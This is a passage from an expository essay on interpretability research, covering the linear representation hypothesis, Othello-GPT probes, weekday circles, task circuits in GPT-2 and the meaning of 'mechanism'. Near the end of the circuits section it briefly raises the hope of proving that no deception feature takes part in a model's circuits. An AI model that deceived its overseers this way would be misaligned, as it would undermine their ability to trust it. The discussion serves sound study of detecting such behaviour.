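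Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores French along (1, 0) and formality along (0, 1). An activation of (3, 1) then has 3 units of French and 1 of formality. The steering vector for French is (1, 0). The probe for French is also (1, 0), since multiplying it with the activation gives 3. Now multiply every activation by the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which adds the second entry to the first. A steering vector $v$ is a difference between activations, so it becomes $Av$. A probe $w$ has to change in the opposite way to keep giving the same readings, and becomes $A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$ with its rows and columns swapped.

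| | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Steering vector for French | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Probe for French | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe's reading | 3 | 3 |

Every reading is the same as before, but the steering vector and the probe for French, which used to coincide, are now 45 degrees apart. The probe has tilted because formality now runs along (1, 1), and the probe has to be perpendicular to that direction so that formality doesn't affect its reading. If a researcher working in the new coordinates adds the probe to an activation as though it were a steering vector, the text gains two units of French and loses one of formality.

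Superposition involves another kind of object, a whole set of directions with an amount of each for every input. Changing coordinates changes all the directions, as it changes a steering vector, but doesn't change the amounts. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about different objects. They describe a published study that added an array to activations at the array's full length and, separately, removed the array's direction from activations, where the array's length made no difference. The study reported both results as evidence for a single direction.

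Storing features linearly also differs from reading them linearly, although Elhage and colleagues treated the two as going together. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call the first linear representation, meaning that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the amount of that feature. They call the second linear accessibility, meaning that a linear probe can recover each amount.

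The three directions 120 degrees apart satisfy only linear representation. They add up to zero, so any linear probe's outputs for A, B and C must also add up to zero, but a correct probe for A would output 1, 0 and 0. That network needed a ReLU to get the right values.

Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility requires more dimensions than linear storage alone. Suppose a layer has to store $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are present at once. Nonlinear methods can recover the features from a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$. Linear probes need nearly $k^2 \log m$, though this still allows vastly more features than dimensions. A layer could therefore store a feature linearly even though no linear probe can recover it.

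Although a trained network comes with particular coordinates, other coordinates still matter because the architecture allows some changes of coordinates that don't affect what the model computes. For example, an attention head compares positions by multiplying a query vector from one with a key vector from another. Transforming all the queries, and all the keys in the opposite way, leaves every product the same but can change the angles between keys.

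Yao and colleagues discuss a memory-saving method that discards tokens according to the angles between their keys. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead it to discard different tokens. (Many models also rotate queries and keys by position, which restricts the possible changes without removing the problem.)

Claims about angles in the residual stream are easier to defend. As Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, the rescaling step there singles out the zero point and ordinary length. Rotations preserve both, and they change probes and steering vectors in the same way, so a probe and a steering vector that coincide still coincide after a rotation. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network, but they ask researchers to show that it recurs in other training runs before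 attributing it to anything more general.

### Black and white, mine and yours

The hypothesis had a famous reversal in Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, only modestly better than the 27% to 29% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues also altered activations until a nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board. They concluded that any representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form".

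*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) re-examined the same network and relabeled each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the current player.

| Type of probe | Labels | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

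Given whose turn it is, the mine/yours labels and the black/white labels contain the same information, but a linear probe can't convert one set into the other. If +1 stands for my disc and −1 for yours, and +1 stands for Black's turn and −1 for White's, then the product of the two numbers gives the disc's color, with +1 for black and −1 for white. My disc on Black's turn is black (1 × 1), and so is your disc on White's turn (−1 × −1). A linear probe can only weight the two numbers and add them. Whatever the weights, the total averages zero over both the two black cases and the two white ones, so no cutoff separates black from white.

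This also explains the 75% figure. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that recognized the empty squares and guessed the color of the others would be right about three quarters of the time.

Nanda and colleagues used steering to flip squares from "yours" to "mine". The average number of errors in the predicted moves, judged against the altered board, fell from 2.72 to 0.10. The nonlinear method of Li and colleagues had already reduced it to 0.12, so this result doesn't by itself favor the linear account.

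The attention heads provide better evidence, since some attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The rules of the game also support this interpretation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that a player needs only to distinguish mine from yours, because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whichever color they are. That paper reported almost the same probe accuracies.

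Whether the board is represented linearly therefore depends on which features of the board are meant. Black and white seemed the obvious features to people looking at a board, and Nanda and colleagues describe the danger of such choices as "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine studying a network that computes gravity and finding a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance.

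The opposite danger is that a researcher who can redefine the feature after looking at the activations can make almost any representation count as linear, by defining the feature as whatever a linear probe reads. "Mine or yours" isn't open to this suspicion, because the rules of the game give a reason to choose it that doesn't depend on any probe. Without such a reason, the researcher has to choose the feature before running the test.

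### Seven days in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at the shapes the groups formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, and the months did the same in another.

If the days of the week are spaced about 51 degrees apart on a unit circle, starting with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate. A tilted axis can separate all seven days, but no line can keep the days in order and also put Sunday next to Monday.

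A plane might still hold two separate features, such as latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. On the circle, a horizontal coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible vertical coordinates, so the two aren't independent. Real activations meet the definition only approximately, and the researchers measured how close each group came.

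They also tested whether the models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of 49 right, about what guessing would give, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

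The circle refutes the strong form if a feature has to be a single direction and the day of the week is a single feature. It is less of a problem for other forms, because a circle lies in a plane and the component in that plane still adds to the rest of the activation. After an early draft of their paper started an argument about this, Engels and colleagues explained that they regard their features as linear in this sense and call them nonlinear only because each occupies more than one dimension. Yao and colleagues also consider the circle compatible with linearity, since a linear change of coordinates maps planes to planes as well as lines to lines.

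Mackey and colleagues include such shapes in what they call the weak linear representation hypothesis. In their version, an activation is a sum of ordinary directions and points on curved shapes. The weak form in the survey is different because it requires only that some features be directions and places no limits on the others.

Their paper also gives a test for telling the two kinds of component apart. If French is a direction, making a text more French moves the activation further along the line it is already on, whereas a point on a circle moves at right angles to the line from the center. One can therefore find the ways an activation could vary slightly and split the activation into the part that lies along those variations and the part that doesn't.

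Mackey and colleagues tried this on a small network trained to add numbers on a circular scale, like a clock's, and to copy a few other inputs. When they kept only the part along the variations, the network could still copy, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the other part preserved the addition and badly damaged the copying. The distinction was evidently real in that network, but the network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks apart, and near-perfect circles are the easiest case for the test.

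A circle can also appear when none of the input features is two-dimensional. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each word was a feature with its own direction. Because the words were correlated, interference between features could help, whereas it was mostly harmful in earlier toy models of superposition. For example, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", and the higher reading is often correct. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the twelve month directions formed a circle. A linear decoder recovered the months almost perfectly. In wider autoencoders, which had more dimensions available, the month directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

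Prieto and colleagues allow that some circles arise differently. They distinguish features that record whether something is present, such as the word "January", from features that record a value, such as an angle or a map coordinate. A network trained on clock-style addition forms a circle even though no two numbers are correlated in its data, because it needs sines and cosines to calculate the answer. When the researchers kept only the directions that encode these sines and cosines, and replaced the other dimensions (more than 90% of the total) with their averages, the network was still 94% accurate. When they removed only those directions, accuracy fell to 3%. They suggest telling the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the arrangement matches what occurs together in the data.

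That check may be inconclusive for days of the week in a language model. The days are presumably correlated in ordinary text, as months are, but some models also calculate with them. Perhaps the correlations produced a circular arrangement of the days, which the models then learned to use in their calculations.

If the circle records a value, positions between two days should mean something, and the obvious meaning is the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubted that they meant much:

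- Clock times moved the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.
- Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a separate time-of-day direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.
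- When a sentence left the day uncertain, the activation moved towards the center of the circle along one day's spoke, and didn't move around the circle towards the other day.

Gupta and colleagues also examined nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text. The text before a weekday shifted the activations for all seven days together, and once they subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters. An earlier study had reported that steering around the circle changes the model's output smoothly, but that steering was done close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

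So the weekday circle looks more like seven states that share a plane than one continuous quantity. The evidence that models use the plane for weekday arithmetic still stands, since the arithmetic needs only seven positions. Because there are only seven days, gaps are less surprising here than for something continuous. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing color next.

### Could the hypothesis be wrong?

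Lee and colleagues object that the weak form can't be falsified. When someone finds a feature that isn't a direction, a defender can always reply that the weak form only claims that some features are directions.

Taken literally, though, the weak form is true, because it claims only that some features are represented linearly, and "mine or yours" in Othello-GPT is one. The complaint applies to an unstated intermediate version, in which a researcher cites directions found for other features, in other models, as a reason to expect one in the case at hand. The survey blurs the two versions when it objects that supporting examples don't make the weak form "generally true", since a claim about some features doesn't have to hold generally.

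The strong form is easier to falsify, as long as its defenders don't redefine "feature" to escape each counterexample. Smith said such redefinition is common.

The repair that Lee and colleagues propose is to test one claim at a time. A researcher has to name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the collection of inputs. The researcher also has to say whether the claim is about how the representation forms or about how the model uses it. For formation, a feature $f$ is linearly represented if there are weights $W$ and a constant $b$ for which

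$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of inputs, $\ell$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error the researcher will accept. A claim that the model uses the representation also needs an intervention that produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

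Under this definition, with a tolerance of 2%, "mine or yours" is linearly represented in the fourth layer of Othello-GPT, but "black or white" is not. These results are compatible because they concern different features. Whether a feature is linearly represented also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since $W$ can change to compensate.

The claim has to state the tolerance $\varepsilon$. At the earliest point Nanda and colleagues probed, their linear probe was 90.9% accurate, so "mine or yours" passes there if $\varepsilon$ is 10% but fails if it is 5%.

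The survey's definition also counts the day of the week as linearly represented, even though the survey lists the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis. The definition allows a feature to have several categories or coordinates. Seven points around a circle are the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the rest, so a linear classifier with one output per day can identify the day. Counting this as linear may well be the better verdict, but the repaired hypothesis is then no longer that a feature is a direction.

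The repair also gives up generality, because under the new definition each model needs its own linear test. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features, which is reassuring but doesn't remove the need for separate tests. The problem is bigger for people who train sparse autoencoders. They look for features that nobody has named yet, so they can't specify each one in advance and need some general reason to expect features to be directions. Lee and colleagues say that the findings of such studies about particular models can still stand, but that the method loses some of its justification, especially if the researchers haven't tried a nonlinear alternative.

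A hypothesis about *when* linear representations arise could be both general and testable. The survey describes one from Merullo and colleagues (2025), who studied relations between pairs of things in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Relations tended to have a linear form if their pairs often occur together in the training text, as countries and their capitals do, but not if their pairs rarely do, as with companies and their chief executives. Nobody has yet shown that frequency is the cause, but the hypothesis predicts which unexamined relations will be linear, and a very common relation with no linear form would count against it.

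## What "circuit" assumes

Even a complete list of a network's features would leave out how the network computes one from another. Researchers who study this say they are looking for circuits, a word from electronics and neuroscience. Calling part of a neural network a circuit suggests that it works separately from the rest, has fixed wiring and does one job. The amplifier in a radio fits this description. An engineer can take it out and test it on a bench, its wires stay where the factory put them, and it only amplifies. The knee-jerk reflex is similar, with one nerve running from the thigh muscle to the spine and another running back.

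Since 2020 researchers have used the word for several different things, most of which don't have all these properties.

### Circuits in the weights

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them. It shows how the network computes a feature. In InceptionV1, for example, some neurons respond to dog heads facing left and others to dog heads facing right. The two groups inhibit each other over several layers, and later neurons combine their outputs to detect dog heads facing either way.

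This definition doesn't refer to a task or a dataset. The weights are the same for every image, so the wiring is fixed. Anyone who understands a circuit should also be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, which provides a natural test of that understanding.

To draw a circuit, researchers had to choose which connections to ignore, because the parts of the network were never quite separate. Curve detectors have many smaller connections besides their main ones. Information about some parts of a dog's head reaches the final detectors without going through the groups of neurons for left- and right-facing heads. One neuron that detects cars sends its signal to several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

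Researchers pursued the aim of circuit research before they used the word "circuit" for it. Barez and colleagues compare circuit research to work from the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata (diagrams of states and the transitions between them) from recurrent networks.

### A circuit for a task

In a transformer, both the weights and the input text determine which positions exchange information, because attention heads compute this separately for each text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defined a circuit by what it does on a set of sentences.

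The task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". It prefers the right name in 99.3% of sentences built from 15 templates of this kind. The researchers measured this preference by the logit difference, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model finds the right name than the wrong one. The average was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times more likely.

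The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that John has appeared twice. Others use this information to make later heads attend less to John. The last main group, the name movers, copies whichever name it attends to, which by then is usually Mary. These labels are better supported than McDermott's UNDERSTAND. When the researchers worked out what each name mover would write if it attended to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

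To run the circuit without the other heads, Wang and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with their averages over sentences from the same template that contain three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name repeats but keeps what the sentences share, such as their grammar. They also left every MLP block running. The model could still perform the task without any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. So the circuit's 26 heads complete the task only when much of the rest of the network is still running.

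Some of the heads have other functions outside this circuit. Induction heads, for example, were already known for continuing repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate where "John" first appeared.

In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from the whole network, works backwards from the output and tries removing each edge in turn. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays out. A circuit, on this method, is whatever edges remain, and finding it doesn't require knowing what any part of it does.

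### A graph for one prompt

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic began drawing graphs for single prompts. They first built a replacement model, in which a network called a cross-layer transcoder substitutes for the MLP blocks. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In the cross-layer version, each latent can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs.

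For a given prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the MLPs. The effect of one latent on another is then the product of an activation and a weight, and the graph shows the largest of these effects. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a graph might run from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and then to "Austin".

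Such a graph describes the replacement model on one prompt. The replacement model's output matches the original model's exactly, but only because the error terms make up every difference, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Without the error terms, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. The graph also doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did, since their attention patterns are fixed. To test whether the original model works as the graph describes, researchers have to intervene on it, for instance by suppressing the Texas latents' directions and checking whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

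| Kind of circuit | Nodes | What it is a circuit of |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Neurons or directions | How the network computes a feature, on any input |
| For a task | Attention heads, sometimes MLPs | How the network gets a score on a set of prompts |
| For a prompt | Transcoder latents | How a replacement model reaches one output |

Most of the experiments on what the word assumes concern circuits for tasks.

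### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues set three standards for a task circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit does about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model still match after the same damage to both. For every set $K$ of parts of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
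- **Minimality:** every part matters in some situation. For each part $v$, there is a set $K$ of other parts such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a large difference to the circuit's score.

The 26 heads achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. A smaller circuit that left out some of these heads came within 0.1. If faithfulness were the only standard, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation.

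When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, which is why completeness is needed. They called eight of these heads backup name movers and suspected that the model had developed them because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Removing some heads in GPT-2 changed what others did, whereas no part of a radio amplifier takes on a new function when another part fails.

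The 26-head circuit includes the backups, but it still failed the hardest test of completeness. Its heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads. The circuit and the model gave similar results on those. But when they searched for the worst subset, the results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit did better on minimality, since each head made a difference of at least 1% in some situation.

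### Two units with the same job

In the earlier network, two units copied the same label. A variant of it shows how these standards interact. Its input $x$ is 0 or 1, equally often. Two units, $a$ and $b$, both copy $x$, and the network outputs 1 if $a + b > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise, so it always outputs $x$.

As before, setting either unit to zero always leaves the output correct, because the sum is then $x$. Units $a$ and $b$ are therefore each a faithful circuit on their own. Neither circuit can be made smaller, and they share no units.

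Wang and colleagues use a similar example, with two subcircuits in place of the units, to show why completeness matters. Removing $a$ from the circuit $\{a\}$ leaves nothing, so the output is always 0, which is right half the time. Removing $a$ from the full network leaves $b$, which is right every time. So $\{a\}$ isn't complete, but $\{a, b\}$ is. The pair also passes their minimality test, because $a$ matters once $b$ is gone. By these standards the network has only one circuit, which contains both units. Researchers find two competing circuits only if they look for the smallest faithful subgraph and skip the completeness test, which nobody can run in full on a large network.

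"Minimal" has several meanings too. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades:

- Removing some one part breaks the circuit.
- Removing any one part breaks it.
- Removing any set of parts breaks it.
- No faithful circuit has fewer parts.

The second grade isn't sufficient, because a circuit can break whenever one part is removed and work again when two are. In one of their examples, a network combines six units by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The network always outputs its second input, $x_2$. Its first unit copies $x_2$, and the next two both copy $x_1$ and cancel each other out. Those three units form a circuit that breaks if any one of them is removed, yet the first unit alone is enough. Another pair of units, one copying $x_1$ and one computing $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, also passes the third test, though it doesn't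 include the first unit and computes $x_2$ in a different way. Even the fourth grade doesn't guarantee a single answer, as $a$ and $b$ show.

### What the rest of the network is doing

Unit $a$ scored 100% when $b$ was set to zero. If $b$ instead takes the value it had on a random input, $a$ is still right whenever $x$ is 1. When $x$ is 0, $a$ is right only if the random input was also 0, so its score is 75%.

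The threshold matters as well. Suppose the network outputs 1 only if $a + b$ is more than 1.5. In normal use the sum is always 0 or 2, so the two versions of the network behave identically on every input. Their circuits do not:

| Value given to $b$ | Score of $a$, threshold 0.5 | Score of $a$, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 50% |
| Its average, 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Its value on a random input | 75% | 75% |
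| Its value on the opposite input | 50% | 50% |

Whether $a$ is enough by itself depends on how the network responds when the two units' values disagree, which happens only when a researcher intervenes. Setting $b$ to zero isn't a neutral intervention, because it gives the rest of the network the same signal from $b$ as when $x$ is 0.

Published tests of real circuits vary in more ways than this. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two made the same choices. They also found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes.

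Wang and colleagues specified the indirect object circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by removing whole heads. Each remaining head can send its output to any other head in the circuit, so the test result also reflects connections that aren't part of the circuit.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. When Wang and colleagues replaced heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences from the same template, those averages supplied the grammar, and the circuit only had to choose between the names. If everything outside the circuit is set to zero, the circuit has to supply the grammar too. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the ablation and should be reported with a description of it.

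### Many circuits for one task

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real networks have only one good circuit for each task, using networks small enough to list every candidate. In these networks, which were trained on simple logical functions, several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. In the language of the section on latents, the circuit is not identifiable from these tests.

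In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of roughly 32,500. Each got every sentence right with the rest of the network set to zero, and the paper calls circuits that work under this condition sheaves. The two share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Results were similar on eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

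This is strong evidence against the idea that a circuit search will find *the* subgraph responsible for a task. But it is less clear how many separate ways GPT-2 itself has to do the task.

The two circuits mostly use the same components. Each includes about 70% of the network's nodes, and 64% of the nodes in at least one circuit are in both. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starts shared 18.5% of their edges. Two random sets of edges of this size would share about 2%, so the searches tend to select some edges over others.

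The two circuits also aren't spare copies of each other, unlike $a$ and $b$ in the toy network, where $b$ still works perfectly after $a$ is removed. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The 96 shared edges may be essential in GPT-2, or the second circuit may work only when most of the network is off. The test with zeros shows only what a subgraph does when the rest of the network is off, so it can't establish Chen and colleagues' claim that their circuits are all active during normal operation.

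Their smallest circuit, for example, is a chain of three edges, from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 10.7, and from there to the output. By itself, it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. But Wang and colleagues had already found head 10.7 and named it a negative name mover, because it lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the intact model, it mainly attends to Mary, so it works against the right answer.

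A likely explanation is that the head has no information about where to attend, because the three edges supply what it copies but nothing to the parts that direct its attention. It should therefore attend equally to every position and lower a name's score each time it appears. John appears twice and Mary once, so John's score falls further and Mary ends up with the higher score. If so, this is a correct method for the task and a fairly faithful circuit, but it isn't what the head does in the intact model.

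Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable. When they banned all three, the search failed on the full task, with 52% accuracy. It succeeded when they split the sentences by whether the answer is the first or second name. But this makes the tasks easier, because if the answer is always the first name, a circuit can copy that name without checking which one repeats.

Some of their other results suggest that a stricter test would leave fewer circuits. They ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it tried the heads within a layer. This order is arbitrary, but it can affect the result. In the toy network, an algorithm will remove whichever of $a$ and $b$ it tries first and keep the other. With zeros as the replacement values, 4% of the edges that appeared in any of GPT-2's circuits appeared in all of them. With values from other sentences, 29% did, and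 these made up about half the edges in an average circuit.

Changing the score had a similar effect. With edge pruning, another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. None of these changes produced a unique circuit, but they show that part of the variety comes from how little the usual test requires.

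### Why there might be so many

Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that multiple circuits should be common. A large network has far more subgraphs than there are outputs that tests can distinguish, so some subgraphs must give nearly the same output.

Suppose any 10 out of 20 edges make a circuit, and a circuit's output is the sum of its edges' separate effects. There are 184,756 such circuits. If a test on one prompt can distinguish 1,000 output values, at least 185 circuits must share the same value. This guarantee weakens quickly as the test gets harder. With two prompts, there are a million possible pairs of values, so every circuit could have its own pair.

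The theorem assumes that edges have roughly separate, additive effects near the full network's normal behavior, which is questionable when a researcher removes 96% of the edges. The counting argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Both could get the task wrong, so the theorem must separately assume that their outputs stay close to the full model's. The theorem explains why many faithful circuits could exist if any do, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

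### Ninety heads

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) describe a circuit whose parts are groups of attention heads. They gave models a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write information about what kind of sentence each one is into the position of its label. About ninety later heads, called readers, attend to labels whose sentences match the new one and copy them. Another two dozen, called brakes, work against whichever label came last.

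No single reader head is necessary. Removing the most important one reduced the odds of the right label by about 9%. Removing twenty reader heads together reduced the odds by about 52%, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

This differs from the redundancy of $a$ and $b$, where either unit is enough, because here each reader adds too little to be enough alone. Gao and Gao measured how much each head contributes directly to the answer and found that none could account for more than about a seventh of a typical strong answer. They concluded that there can't be a single responsible head. One prediction from this reasoning got only weak support. Removing the seven largest direct contributors lowered the score by about half the smallest drop they had predicted, and the result was also consistent with no effect.

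Gao and Gao use "circuit" differently from the work on curve detectors. They found the same roles in three models, but different heads filled them, and the work was spread across fewer heads in some models than in others. They often describe a group of heads by the direction it reads or writes, without relying on any particular member. Their usage is closer to that of an engineer, who would still call an amplifier the same circuit after replacing half its components if the design stayed the same. This usage gives up most of the claim about separate parts but keeps the claim that the computation has stages, for which they have good evidence from interventions.

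Circuits for the indirect object task vary between models too. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier studies in which GPT-2 small and medium used the same circuit, while the Pythia models used a different one. Larger Pythia models needed more components for what appeared to be the same method. So "the indirect object circuit" refers to a circuit in GPT-2, and other networks may do the task differently.

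### If there are several, are they still circuits?

Chen and colleagues don't think their results make circuits meaningless. They describe each circuit as one of many valid ways to do the task. A defender could go further and say that redundancy is a fact about the network that a good method should reveal, and no reason to doubt that the circuits exist.

This reply is right about the toy network. "Unit $a$ can do the task with $b$ at zero" and "unit $b$ can do it with $a$ at zero" are both true, and together they describe how the network is built. It would be a mistake to find one of the units and call it *the* circuit. The reply also works for the backup name movers, because Wang and colleagues found them by damaging the model and could describe what these heads did before and after the damage.

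It works less well for the circuits that share 4.1% of their edges. To call them redundant, we would need evidence that the intact network uses both, and removing one of them broke the task although most of the other was still there. Some of these circuits may be methods that appear only when a researcher turns off most of the network, as the three-edge chain probably is. Their existence is still a fact about the weights, but it doesn't tell us how GPT-2 ordinarily finds the right name. (Whether any network has a single correct decomposition is a further question, which comes up again with "mechanism".)

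Someone who wants to know whether a component *can* contribute to a behavior needs only one faithful circuit that contains it. Elhage and colleagues hoped for the harder demonstration that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. A faithful circuit without such a feature wouldn't show this, because the model might produce the same behavior through another circuit that has one. Researchers would need a complete circuit, and the 26 heads found in one of the most careful studies of its kind did not form one.

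## What "mechanism" and "mechanistic" assume

A researcher who has found a circuit for a task often calls it the mechanism behind the task. This is a stronger claim, because a mechanism is supposed to be how the network gets its answer, and a subgraph can score well by a method that the intact network never uses, as the three-edge chain in GPT-2 probably does. How much stronger the claim is depends on what the researcher means by "mechanism", a word to which philosophers, statisticians and programmers have each given a meaning.

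### Parts that work together

In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce some change. A heart, for example, pumps blood because its chambers contract in a fixed order while its valves open and close. The chambers and valves are entities, contracting and opening are activities, and the order is part of the organization. A heart cut into pieces has the same entities, but it can't pump blood because they are no longer organized in this way.

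Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. Williams and colleagues give the example of a neuron firing, which counts as one activity in an account of a brain circuit but has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. On this view, no single level is the mechanistic one, and lower levels aren't more real than higher ones.

Craver also proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change the phenomenon, and changing the phenomenon should change what the part does. The unit $u$, which copied the label "French" but had no outgoing weights, passes only the second half of this test. Its value changes when the network reads a French letter, but changing its value does not change the output.

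*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) applies the philosophers' account to neural networks, with the curve detectors as its main case. Researchers decompose a task into smaller ones, localize each in some part of the network, and recompose the parts to see whether they do the whole task. The curve researchers sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families and traced the weights between them. They also tested artificial curves with various colors and fills, which ruled out the rival explanation that the curve detectors recognized a fixed set of curved objects.

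Kästner and Crook regard the curve detector with hand-set weights as a severe test of the researchers' account, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were wrong. That seems fair, because the original circuit has more than 50,000 weights, and an account that fits in a few English sentences was enough to build something that behaves much like it.

The philosophers' account assumes that a system divides into parts with fairly stable functions. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson warned in 1993 that this working assumption can fail if the parts depend too heavily on one another. Curve detectors fit the assumption well, but the backup heads in GPT-2 fit it less well because they take over the copying when researchers remove other heads.

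### A function in a causal model

"Mechanism" has a much simpler meaning in causal modeling, where a mechanism is a function that gives one variable's value from the values of others. A causal model is a set of variables with one such function for each.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a puzzle from psychology that humans and chimpanzees can solve but other primates apparently can't. The solver sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If same(·,·) is 1 when two things are the same and 0 when they differ, one algorithm for the puzzle is

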